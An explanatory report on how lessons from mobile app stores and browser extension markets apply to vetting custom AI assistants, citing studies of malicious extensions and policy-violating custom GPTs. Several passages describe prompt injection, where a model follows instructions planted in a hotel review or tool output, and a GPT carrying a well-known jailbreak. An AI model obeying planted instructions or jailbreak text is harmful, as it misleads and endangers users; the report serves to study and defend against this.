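# What mobile app stores and browser extension markets teach about vetting custom AI assistants

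## What custom assistants are made of and what a store can inspect

A custom assistant is a general-purpose AI model that somebody has set up for a particular job and offers to other people. Setting one up often takes no programming. For example, a teacher can make a tutor by writing a page of instructions, uploading a syllabus and switching on web search, and strangers can then open it from a store's catalogue. The underlying model is called a foundation model, and many assistants share the same one. The creator is the person or firm that configures the assistant. The store operator is the company or community that runs the catalogue and decides what goes into it. Vetting is everything the operator does to keep harmful listings out and to find and remove the ones that got in.

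App stores and extension markets have been vetting software for much longer than assistant stores have. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and Google opened the Chrome Web Store in 2010. A browser extension is a small program that runs inside a web browser and can, with permission, read or change the pages its user visits. Apps and extensions both reach the store as packages of code, which reviewers can examine before anyone installs them. How much of this practice carries over to assistants depends on what their reviewers are given to inspect.

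### The parts, and who can see them

An LLM app (one built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots) depends on computing power that the platform supplies, whereas a mobile app generally runs on the user's own device (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, *LLM App Store Analysis*, 2024). So the operator of an assistant store usually hosts the assistants as well as listing them, and can see far more of their use than a phone-app store can see of an app on a customer's phone.

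OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are configured versions of its chatbot ChatGPT, illustrate the basic parts of a custom assistant. *GPTs in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists the parts a GPT can have. Instructions set the assistant's behaviour, tone and limits; engineers call this text a system prompt, and the model receives it before the user's first message. Knowledge files are documents the assistant can consult. Capabilities are built-in tools such as web search or image generation. A GPT can also reach outside services through "apps", which the user connects, or "actions", for which the creator defines the link to the service, but it can't use both at once.

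People who use a GPT see little of this. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a creator can let others chat with a GPT, view its settings or edit it, but a GPT in the public store allows only chatting. Visitors to the store may see the name, description, category, capabilities, sample prompts, ratings and some details about the creator, but not the instructions or files. The creator cannot read individual conversations with the GPT, while OpenAI holds those conversations as well as the instructions and files.

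The store cannot see inside the services a GPT connects to. When a GPT uses one, relevant parts of what the user typed may go to a third party, and OpenAI states that it does not audit or control how those services use or store the data. So a creator who cannot read a conversation inside ChatGPT may still receive parts of it on their own server.

OpenAI is now replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which move more of the product to that server. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes a plugin as a package of skills, an MCP server, or both. A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which explains when to use a procedure and what steps to follow. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. An MCP server offers tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic. The server defines which tools the model can call and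 what each one accepts and returns. The creator operates the server, and can update its behaviour independently and observe the requests it receives.

A store may have very little to review. One example skill in OpenAI's developer documentation consists of a name, a one-line description and two sentences of plain English that tell the model to search a documentation server, answer the question and link to its sources. A second file gives the server's address. A reviewer can read both files in a few seconds but can't tell from them what the server will return after the review.

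Whether a plugin's scripts run depends on where the user opens it. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, share one plugin directory, but ChatGPT's standard chat currently does not execute an installed plugin's scripts, though it can read the reference files, according to OpenAI help pages cited in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026). A plugin can also contain hooks, which are commands that run at set points while the agent works, but installing the plugin on the web does not deploy the hook scripts. The same listing can therefore act as a document for one user and run code for another, so a store that reviews it only once has to review it as a running program.

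The last part is the foundation model, which no creator submits. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one, which can change how an assistant behaves even if its creator edits nothing. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ordinary chats and GPTs on 11 March 2026, and business and education customers lost GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs after 3 April. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a user reported a reproducible fault after the rollout of GPT-5.6, in which a custom GPT failed to reuse, on the next turn, data it had just fetched from a connected service. This single complaint doesn't establish the cause, but one would expect a change of model to produce faults of this kind.

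### How the marketplaces developed

OpenAI has used the word "plugin" twice. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 connected ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in late 2023 and opened the GPT Store in January 2024. Having moved on to custom GPTs, it withdrew the plugins that year.

The size of that store is hard to determine. When it opened, OpenAI said that people had created more than 3 million GPTs. Zhao and colleagues give that number as the store's size, but it presumably includes many GPTs that only their makers ever opened. Januschewsky cites an Originality.ai estimate of about 159,000 active GPTs in the store a few weeks after the opening. GPTs App, an independent index, listed 801,185 on 1 April 2024. Even the lowest of these figures is a large number of items for a new store to screen.

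Companies other than OpenAI also ran stores. In the 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues, the store with the most web traffic was Character.AI, where users make characters for others to talk to. It had at least 200 million visits a month. Several smaller sites in the survey specialised in companionship and role-play for adults.

In December 2025 OpenAI moved closer to a conventional app store by taking submissions for a directory of ChatGPT apps, which are interactive services built on MCP. Until then only pilot partners such as Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow, and later some dozens of other well-known products, could offer apps inside the chatbot. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI would review every new submission before listing it, whereas for the GPT Store, OpenAI's help page says only that a GPT "may be checked automatically" before publication.

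In 2026, community registries of skills grew up around AI agents that run on a user's own computer. The best known is ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. The big companies also began to agree on a package format that year. In July, OpenAI merged its app directory with the plugins it had been building for Codex, according to the software vendor Alpic (2026). On 6 August, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two smaller firms published a shared format for skills and MCP settings, with Google joining as a maintainer. Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026) counts six products that supported it on the first day. A common format lets creators, honest or dishonest, take a package that one store has rejected to another without rewriting it.

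OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. By August 2026 personal accounts could no longer create them, and OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the day they stop working. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications staff from Comms With AI, confirmed that date against OpenAI's pages on 4 December, and Januschewsky did the same on 7 December. Certain workspaces for American government work and large companies with an approved deferral have until 28 February 2027 (OpenAI's earlier notices gave 11 February). OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* explains that the date for a public GPT depends on the workspace where its creator made it, so a few public GPTs could keep working after 11 December.

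Creators can convert a GPT into a plugin. The instructions become a skill, and the knowledge files and connected apps carry over. Actions, the choice of model and the sharing settings do not, as THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported in October. Each converted plugin starts out private, so a creator who wants the old audience back has to publish again, in a directory whose guidelines OpenAI describes as the minimum standard for staying listed. This gives OpenAI an unusual chance to screen all its existing GPTs a second time.

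Google is making the same move with Gems, its custom versions of the Gemini assistant. Users could share a Gem much as they share a Google Doc, and the recipient could use, edit or copy it (Google Workspace, *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls*, 2025). On 30 September, Google announced that skills would replace Gems (Tokuno, *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*, 2026). The first timetable, set out the same day, let people keep creating and editing Gems after 17 November (McNeal, *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills*, 2026). Google then moved faster for personal accounts, making their Gems read-only on 17 November, and will remove them on 17 December (Siddiqui, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*, 2026). Business customers keep theirs until at least March 2027 and schools until June.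 Comms With AI found that Microsoft and Anthropic have announced no comparable retirement for Copilot and Claude, but both assistants now accept skill files.

Most of the research on how often custom assistants break a store's rules examined GPTs from 2023 to 2025. Those findings should apply reasonably well to the written part of a plugin, which is the same kind of text as a GPT's instructions. They are much less useful for MCP servers and scripts, where the record of browser extensions is probably the better guide.

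### Two kinds of harm, and a third route

Vetting has to deal with two kinds of bad item, and methods that work on one can fail completely on the other. A malicious item is built to harm the person who installs it. For example, a skill might offer to tidy a user's notes but also contain an instruction to download a program that copies the passwords saved in the browser. A policy-violating item breaks the store's rules by doing what its user wants, such as rewriting a student's bought essay until it gets past the university's detection software.

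The creator of the password thief must hide what it does, and its victims will complain once they find out. Users of the essay assistant have no reason to complain and may give it five stars. Its creator will probably advertise the forbidden function in the title, since that's how customers find it. A store can therefore find it easily, but will have more difficulty deciding what the rule covers and applying it evenly. A medical assistant that gives wrong doses fits neither description, because its creator didn't intend the errors and its users don't want them. A store can act against it only if the store has a rule about medical advice.

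Harm can also come from outside the listing. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that material, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the creator.

Inspecting the submission can't rule this out, because the hostile text is not part of it, and the creator may be honest. A store can assess beforehand how much damage the assistant could cause if it followed hostile instructions, which depends largely on its permissions.

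### The comparison with apps and extensions

| Item | What the creator submits | Where it runs | Same input, same output? | Who controls the part that can change later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app | A compiled program and the permissions it requests | The user's phone, often with the creator's servers behind it | Mostly | The creator, through updates and those servers |
| Browser extension | A package of code and the permissions it requests | The user's browser | Mostly | The creator, through updates and any data the extension fetches |
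| Custom GPT | Instructions, reference files, a choice of tools | OpenAI's servers; actions run on an outside service | No | The creator (text), OpenAI (model), the outside service (its replies) |
| Plugin with skills only | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts | The model on its company's servers; scripts only where the product executes them | No | The creator (text and scripts), the model company (model) |
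| Plugin with an MCP server | A server address and tool descriptions, with or without skills | The model on its company's servers; the tools on the creator's | No | The creator (server), the model company (model) |

The entry in the fourth column is "no" because language models normally choose each next word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. An assistant that refuses a forbidden request once may grant it on the fifth try. The behavior of apps also varies with the time of day or the user's location, but a tester who controls those conditions can usually reproduce it.

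The gap in the last column is narrower than it looks. Many mobile apps fetch their content from a server that the store never inspects, and an MCP server is in much the same position. The model is the new element. In the older markets, the nearest equivalent to a model update is a phone's operating system update, which can break an app but rarely changes the information an app gives its user.

### Four parties to any failure

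Suppose a travel assistant sends a user to a fake payment page. The creator may have written the page's address into the assistant's instructions. Or the creator may have done nothing wrong, and somebody broke into the hotel-search service that the assistant queries, which the service's operator should have secured. The address may also have been in a hotel review, with a planted instruction to recommend it that the model followed. In that case, the company that trained the model is partly responsible. The store operator is also partly responsible if it skipped a check that would have caught the page, or left the listing up after receiving a complaint.

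One firm often fills two of these four roles (model company, store operator, creator and operator of a connected tool). In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the model company and the store operator. The creator of a plugin with an MCP server usually runs that server too. On Poe, a store owned by the question-and-answer company Quora, many assistants run on other firms' models, so Quora cannot fix problems in those models.

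Each party also sees a different part of what went wrong. The tool's operator knows what its server received and returned, and the model company can know what the model did with the server's reply. When ChatGPT's app directory opened, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI made developers responsible for data once they received it, but had not clarified whether OpenAI kept its own log of what passed between ChatGPT and an app.

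## How app stores and extension stores screen submissions

Developers submit a description and screenshots along with the program. Apple's App Store, the Chrome Web Store and Google Play (the main store for Android phones) combine automated checks with human reviewers. The operators don't publish their exact tests, presumably because attackers would design around them. Some of the best information about Apple's process comes from a lawsuit by the games company Epic that went to trial in 2021.

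### From upload to decision

Google Play's checks start before a developer submits an app. Its developer website shows warnings about common faults, such as broken privacy-policy links and improper use of permissions, according to Google's account of its safety work in 2025. Google also runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes.

Some of these checks are static analysis, in which software examines the package without running it. At Apple, static analysis covers the app's size, in-app purchases, keywords, description and entitlements (the special system powers it claims), according to trial documents described in MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). Apple also looks for private APIs (system functions it reserves for its own software) and for a close resemblance to an existing app, as 9to5Mac reported from the testimony of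 Trystan Kosmynka, one of the heads of the App Store. Google (2016) described an Android scanner that compares each app with a database of signatures, which are fingerprints of known bad apps. This is quick and takes few resources but can't detect anything new, so Google also looks for partial similarities.

The stores also run the program in a test environment and record what it does, which engineers call dynamic analysis. Apple's tests record battery use, the files the app opens and its requests for the camera or microphone. Google uses dynamic analysis because some apps leave no trace of an attack in the package and download the harmful code from a server once they are running. But a tester sees only what happens during the test. Malicious extensions may wait for some time, or for an outside signal, before doing anything wrong, as Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass point out in *Two Heads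 are Better Than One*, a comparison of the Chrome and Microsoft Edge extension stores. Apple concedes in *About App Store security* that an app might hide its behaviour completely during review, and relies on users' complaints to expose it.

Other signals concern the developer. Google checks whether the person behind an app has been associated with harmful apps before. SecurityWeek reported that Google has also rated each developer based on the ratings of their apps. Chrome Web Store reviewers may look more closely at new developers, new extensions, requests for dangerous permissions and large code changes, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, so an honest newcomer may have to wait longer. Most reviews there take a few days, but some take weeks.

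Google combines such signals using machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples to tell harmful apps from safe ones. Tetali (2018), in *Keeping 2 billion Android devices safe with machine learning*, reported that these systems detected 60.3% of the malware that Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, identified in 2017. Human experts reviewed each newly identified harmful app, and Google fed the confirmed cases back into the algorithm. The 60.3% is a share of the malware that Google found by any method, so it doesn't measure how much Google missed.

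The stores differ in which submissions people review. At Apple, a person reviews every app, checking that the description and screenshots are accurate and that the app doesn't ask for sensitive data it doesn't need. Google Play uses automated models for clear cases and trained staff for cases that require an understanding of context (Google, *Enforcement Process*). The Chrome Web Store reviews every new item automatically and regularly conducts manual reviews of items that pose an increased risk to users (Google, *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*). Many low-risk extensions therefore probably reach the public without human review.

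Apple's reviewers can't spend long on each app. Cult of Mac, citing CNBC, reported that they had a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day and typically decided on each in 5 or 10 minutes. Apple had about 500 reviewers in the early 2020s, according to PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually*. To handle last year's 9.1 million submissions, 500 reviewers working 250 days a year would each have to decide on about 73 a day, or one every six or seven minutes. Apple may have hired more reviewers since. It now also uses AI to find malicious patterns, compare apps with one another and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that reviewers know where to look. In a few minutes, a reviewer can notice that a calculator app requests access to the user's contacts, but is unlikely to find a well-hidden attack.

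The store then approves or rejects the submission. If Apple rejects an app, the developer can fix the fault and try again. When Google Play rejects an update, the previous version stays available and the rejection doesn't count against the developer's account. The Chrome Web Store normally emails the developer to say which policy the extension broke, but it withholds the details in cases of malware because an attacker could use them to improve the next attempt.

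### What the rejection figures measure

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The rejections included over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Apple sorts the rejections by guideline chapter. One submission can break rules in several chapters, so the figures below add up to about 2.7 million.

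| Chapter of the guidelines | Typical problems | Rejections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Crashes, unfinished apps, inaccurate descriptions, hidden features | 1,354,418 |
| Legal | Privacy violations, infringement of intellectual property | 495,673 |
| Design | Copycats, spam, apps that do too little | 415,532 |
| Business | Improper payment or subscription methods | 283,820 |
| Safety | Sexual or violent content, risk of physical harm | 151,159 |
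| Other | | 4,145 |

Half of the listed grounds fall under Performance and only about 6% under Safety. The Safety share understates the amount of harmful software, because privacy violations come under Legal and hidden features under Performance. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, over 371,000 for copying other apps, being spam or otherwise misleading users, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Rejections for hidden or undocumented features, probably the group closest to deliberate deception of the reviewers, make up about 1% of the total.

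Apple also blocked more than 2.5 million submissions from TestFlight, its service for trying out unfinished apps, because of fraud or security concerns, according to the same announcement. That is more than the 2.1 million rejections, so the TestFlight blocks can't all be included in that figure. They suggest that Apple stops a good deal of suspect software outside the main review, though Apple doesn't say how many different apps or developers were involved.

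A store's rejection rate doesn't measure how well it protects users. If a store receives 1,000 submissions, ten of them malicious, and rejects 230, its rejection rate is 23% whether it caught all ten or none. Measuring protection would require knowing how many malicious items got through, and the store can count only those that someone later discovers. The rejection rate also excludes apps removed after approval, such as the nearly 59,000 that Apple removed in 2025 because they had changed after approval in order to commit fraud.

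Apple also counts submissions rather than apps, so an app that passes on its fourth try adds three rejections to the total. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. Some of the corrections made after those rejections will have spared users a crash or a privacy leak, which is a different benefit from keeping out criminals.

Changes in rejection rates over time are just as hard to interpret. In 2019 Apple received 4,808,685 submissions and rejected 36%. By 2025 submissions had nearly doubled, which Apple attributes partly to AI programming tools, and the rejection rate had fallen by 13 percentage points. Developers may have become better at following the rules, reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of apps may have changed.

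Google Play blocked more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. The figures were 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts in 2024, and 2.28 million and 333,000 in 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google gives no total for the apps it reviewed in 2025, so its rejection rate can't be compared with Apple's. It presents the figures as evidence that its defences discourage bad actors. That may be right, but the count would also fall if more bad apps got through review, or if the new checks before submission led honest developers to correct mistakes earlier.

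### WebEval and the few that got away

A better measure is the detection rate, the share of malicious items that the store catches. Google researchers published a detection rate for the Chrome Web Store in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015). The paper describes WebEval, a system that examined each extension's code and permissions, its behaviour in a test browser, and its developer's record. Human experts worked alongside the software and corrected it.

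Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything submitted to the store. Unlike Apple's 23%, this figure excludes bugs and poor descriptions. WebEval's detection rate was 96.5%, though the true rate was probably somewhat lower because malware that was never recognised can't be counted. Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

Even so, fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped immediate detection and infected more than 50 million Chrome users. They averaged over half a million victims each. A detection rate counts every extension equally, regardless of how many users it has. Extensions that escape detection have time to become popular, so a few misses can cause most of the harm. A store may therefore prevent more harm by reviewing fast-growing items again than by slightly improving its initial screening.

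The attackers made money mostly from web traffic and tracking users, and less from the banking theft or email spam common in other malware. Users may not notice an extension recording which pages they visit, so stores would presumably be slow to learn of this type of attack from complaints.

### A classifier that worked in the laboratory

WebEval is now over ten years old, and Google hasn't published a comparable measurement of its successor. Outside researchers have tried to measure how well automated detection works on more recent extensions. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) collected 7,140 extensions published between 2017 and 2023 that Google had removed as malware. For comparison, they used 63,598 extensions that were still in the store and had last changed before 2023, and assumed these were harmless.

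The researchers built three classifiers, programs that sort extensions into malicious and benign. The first analysed patterns in the structure of the source code. The second used only metadata, such as permissions, the number of files, words in the description and reviews, and how many extensions the developer had published. The third used both. Each classifier combined the votes of 300 decision trees to judge an extension. They trained the classifiers on a random 80% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

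In this test, the combined classifier was right 98.4% of the time and caught 95.4% of the malicious extensions. Of the 1,505 extensions it flagged, 159 were harmless, so its precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) was 89%. Counting only extensions flagged by all three classifiers raised precision to 98%. Metadata alone did slightly better than code alone. Malicious extensions, for example, contained many more files, and their developers had published a median of 18 extensions, compared with one for developers of harmless extensions.

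The researchers then ran the classifiers on 35,462 extensions from the live store that had appeared or changed in 2023. All three classifiers flagged 1,131 of them. Google had removed 28 of these as malware before the team began checking by hand. The team examined another 200, some of which took hours, and found that 40 were malicious and 12 more looked suspicious. It thus confirmed 20% of the extensions it examined, or about 30% counting the 28 Google had removed. The team drew the 200 from groups with similar code rather than at random, so the precision for all 1,131 could be higher or lower. Nobody can calculate the classifiers' accuracy on all 35,462 extensions, because no one knows how many of the other 34,331 are malicious.

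The result also depends on what counts as malicious. Of the 40 confirmed cases, 22 sent the user's internet address, operating system and an identifying number to outside servers. Six stole login details for popular websites, which is much worse. A stricter definition would lower the precision further. The exercise took a lot of manual work, but it found real problems. The 68 malicious extensions (the 40 and the 28) had all passed Google's own review and had more than 13 million users between them.

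The classifier with 98% precision in the laboratory did much worse on the live store, partly because malware is rarer there. One in ten extensions in the laboratory collection was malicious, whereas Google had already screened the live ones. When malware is scarce, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even if the false-alarm rate is low. But scarcity explains only part of the drop. In the laboratory, all three classifiers together wrongly flagged 25 of roughly 12,300 harmless extensions. That rate would produce about 60 false alarms among the 30,004 live extensions that all three could process, yet the hand check of just 200 extensions found nearly 150 apparent false alarms.

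Rosenzweig and colleagues also point to concept drift: both malicious and harmless extensions change over time, so what a classifier learned from old examples becomes outdated. They tested this by removing all the malicious extensions of 2023 from the training data and then running the classifiers on them. The combined classifier, which had missed about 4% of older malware, missed 66% of the new malware. The code classifier missed 79% and the metadata classifier 54%. The first test had hidden this problem because its random split let the classifiers train on malware from the same period as the malware they had to find.

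Some of the drift clearly came from Manifest V3, a new technical format that Google introduced for extensions. Malicious extensions in this format began to appear in the data for 2021, and the combined classifier, trained on earlier years, caught only 16% of them. A year later, after training on the first examples, it caught 45%. Changing trends among attackers also contributed. The word "wallpaper" in an extension's summary was one of the strongest warning signs in 2021 and 2022, because of a wave of dubious extensions that changed the look of new browser tabs, but it had dropped out of the top five by 2023.

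Retraining the classifier with just 15 correctly labelled extensions a month gave good results when they were the ones it was least certain about. Adding 15 at random was often worse than adding none. Labelling that many takes fairly little expert work. The classifier still performed poorly in some months when the new extensions were very different from the old.

Buying a general malware scanner doesn't seem to be an alternative. The researchers submitted their 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 70 commercial security products. Only 173 of the extensions, or 2.4%, triggered detections from more than one product.

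Google's own screening may not be as weak as the researchers' classifiers, because Google has information that outsiders lack, including submissions it rejected, and can retrain whenever it likes. Outsiders have to learn from incomplete public records of removals. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 72% of the extensions removed from the Chrome store had no published reason, so it isn't clear whether Google or the developer took them down. But the researchers' metadata included ratings, reviews and user numbers, which a store doesn't have when it screens a new submission because no one has installed the extension yet.

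### What these methods presuppose

Static analysis works only if the analyst or their software can read the code. In 2018, Google banned obfuscated code (code deliberately made hard to understand) from the Chrome Web Store. ITPro's *Google to lock down Chrome extensions* reports that over 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions Google was blocking at the time contained such code. The ban lets the store reject an unreadable package without proving what it does.

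A custom assistant's instructions are in plain language, but reading them isn't enough to tell what the assistant will do. If a browser extension's package contains no code for reading the browsing history, and the extension can't fetch more code from elsewhere, then it won't read the browsing history. A tutoring assistant's instructions may never mention medicine, but the underlying model can still answer a medical question. It may also ignore a prohibition that the creator wrote in good faith. Signature matching is also less effective for assistants, because a creator can express the same harmful request in countless wordings or in another language. When a plugin relies on an MCP server, the code that matters is the server's, and the package doesn't include it.

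Dynamic analysis relies on a program behaving the same way for users as it did for testers. An app or extension can behave differently by detecting the test or waiting until it's over, but only if its developer designed it to. A custom assistant can do so without anyone intending it, because its answers vary from one run to the next. If an assistant gives a forbidden answer in one conversation out of twenty, a reviewer who tries ten conversations has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing nothing wrong.

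Some of the older checks don't depend on either assumption. A store can check an assistant much as it checks an extension, by examining the creator's history, the permissions requested and whether the description is honest. In the 2025 study, the classifier that used only this kind of metadata also had the smallest drop in performance when the malware changed, though it still missed more than half of the malware.

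## Testing how an assistant behaves before it is listed

Reading a custom assistant's instructions catches some problems. *GPTracker*, a large survey of misused GPTs by Shen, Shen and colleagues, describes one that suggested a question to visitors about crossing borders illegally. The plain GPT-4o model refused to answer the question, but the GPT answered it. The researchers got the GPT to reveal its instructions and found a well-known jailbreak, a text that tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. A reviewer at OpenAI, who can see the instructions, would have recognised it at once.

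Other problems can't be found by reading the text. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested a popular GPT advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents. When they asked it for a university essay, it wrote one in full, which they counted as a breach of OpenAI's rule against academic dishonesty. Its creator may never have thought about essays, since the underlying model will write them for anyone. Reviewers therefore have to test an assistant with actual requests to find out what it will do.

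A store can't leave this testing to its users. Of the roughly 6,200 medical GPTs in *Do No Harm?* (2026), 86% had fewer than 100 conversations and 91% had no ratings.

### From a policy clause to a verdict

Rodriguez and colleagues automated the whole process, from finding GPTs to judging their answers. They started with three clauses of OpenAI's rules, on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. The clauses are so short that a model gives unstable verdicts when it applies them to borderline cases. The privacy clause, for instance, only bars creators from compromising the privacy of others. So the researchers expanded each clause into a list of specific prohibitions. Under privacy, for example, a GPT must not ask for passwords, help anyone monitor a person without authorisation or give usable advice on phishing (tricking people into handing over their login details).

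Expanding a policy clause involves some interpretation. OpenAI's clause bans GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", while the expanded version also bans romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language. A GPT for practising dialogue in a romance novel might break the expanded version but not OpenAI's clause. The researchers accept that OpenAI has the final say on what counts as a violation.

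Next, they gave GPT-4o the name and description of each GPT and had it write ten test prompts. Some were direct, such as a request for the steps to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without consent. Others were deceptive, hiding the same kind of request in a story. A program then typed the prompts into ChatGPT's website, pausing whenever it reached the limit of 50 messages in three hours. Finally, GPT-4o checked each prompt and answer against the expanded policy and returned a verdict with a short reason.

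A model acting as judge needs to be checked against human labels, which only works if the people labelling agree with one another. Three of the researchers independently labelled 30 pairs of prompts and answers, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.83 for direct prompts but only 0.13 for deceptive ones. The three had written the rules together but still couldn't agree on whether, for example, a fictional fraudster's speech broke them, so they had no correct answers to check the model against. They therefore dropped the deceptive prompts and used five direct ones per GPT.

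One researcher then labelled 40 direct pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge got 39 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.975. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was also 0.975. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and one mistake in 40 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 13%. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, so the test may miss kinds of violation that the model doesn't recognise, because it would neither write prompts to test for them nor flag them.

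Small errors by the judge also add up over several answers. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, about 12% of compliant GPTs would fail a test of five prompts. Only 7.4% of cybersecurity GPTs actually failed, so the judge's false alarm rate must have been below 2.5%, at least in that area.

### What 782 custom GPTs did when asked

The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking" and found 821 GPTs, of which they could test 782. Of those 782, 459 (58.7%) gave at least one answer that broke the rules.

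The failure rate was 98.0% among romantic GPTs, about two-thirds among academic GPTs and 7.4% among cybersecurity GPTs. The overall rate therefore depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search returned, and is not an estimate of the share of violators in the whole store. GPTs with more chats were very slightly more likely to comply, but the correlation was too weak to be useful to a store.

The team then sent the same prompts to plain ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which worked for 688 of the 782 sets. GPT-4 got the same overall verdict as the custom GPT in 93.0% of cases, and GPT-4o in 92.7%. Of the 688 sets, the custom GPTs failed on 382 (55.5%) and plain GPT-4 failed on 362 (52.6%). Customisation therefore added only about three percentage points to the failure rate, and most of the violations came from the model that OpenAI supplies.

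For essays and monitoring tools, this suggests that rejecting individual GPTs would achieve little. A student who can't find an essay-writing GPT can get the essay from ordinary ChatGPT. The comparison is less informative for romantic companions. The clause covers GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so a general chatbot that plays along with a flirtatious request doesn't break it, but a GPT that presents itself as a girlfriend does. Some romantic GPTs also did things the plain models didn't, such as taking on an explicit romantic persona or linking to outside sites that advertised similar chatbots. The creators' choices clearly mattered in these cases, and a store could act on them.

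OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT. Most users lost access to GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced. Newer models may refuse more or fewer of these requests, so the 58.7% describes custom GPTs as they were when they were tested.

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI replied that it was interested but directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which they considered impractical for so many. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs had disappeared from the store, including one that gave sexual guidance to teenagers and others that simulated romantic partners or helped with academic cheating.

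### When one bad answer is enough

A GPT failed this test if any of its five answers broke the rules. The researchers chose that criterion because they wanted to know whether a GPT could produce forbidden content, not how often it would. But this criterion makes the failure rate depend on the number of questions.

Suppose an assistant breaks a rule in 5% of its answers, independently of its other answers. The chance that it breaks the rule at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five prompts, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. If a single violation counts as a failure, two stores could test identical assistants and report very different failure rates because one used more prompts.

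In practice, an assistant's answers are correlated. An assistant set up as a girlfriend will probably be affectionate in all five answers, and one that refuses the first request for a phishing email will probably refuse the second. In the extreme case, 5% of assistants always break the rule and the rest never do, so the failure rate stays at 5% however many prompts the store uses. The actual correlation presumably lies between that extreme and full independence, and differs from one rule to another.

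For the same reason, readers cannot calculate from the 58.7% how many individual answers were bad. If all the GPTs had been equally prone to violations and their answers independent, violations in about 16% of answers would have produced that figure. The gap between romantic and cybersecurity GPTs shows that they were not equally prone.

A store using such a test would have to fix the number of prompts, repeat each one several times and record the share of bad answers as well as the verdict. It could then limit that share according to the harm involved, since one set of working instructions for a weapon may justify rejection but one affectionate sentence hardly does. Shen and colleagues propose another measure, which compares a suspicious GPT's answers to forbidden questions with those of the original model. If the GPT behaves worse, its creator may have designed it for misuse. This comparison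 would have cleared most of the academic GPTs in the 2025 test and caught the one with the jailbreak.

### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 95%

Other researchers have arrived at very different figures for the same store. Shen and colleagues searched it with 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024, and collected 755,297 GPTs. They estimated that sending each GPT even one prompt would take four to six years under OpenAI's message limits. Instead, they used a small version of GPT-4o to score each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against eleven forbidden uses, including fraud, malware and hate speech.

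The model flagged 3,166 GPTs, and two of the researchers read each listing. They counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed, which left 2,051, or 0.27% of the total. This is a minimum, because the model's cut-off caught only 83% of the misused GPTs in the labelled sample used to tune it, and that sample contained no GPTs with low scores. The researchers' categories of misuse also did not include romantic companionship, so they would not have counted many of the GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues failed.

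The method also can't detect a GPT whose listing looks innocent. To find some of these, the team checked 26,275 web domains in the listings and found 50 malicious ones, linked to 446 GPTs. One creator made 21 GPTs on subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency. Their pages pointed visitors to a site that security products rated as safe, which redirected them to a phishing page. Testing the GPTs through conversation might not have revealed this.

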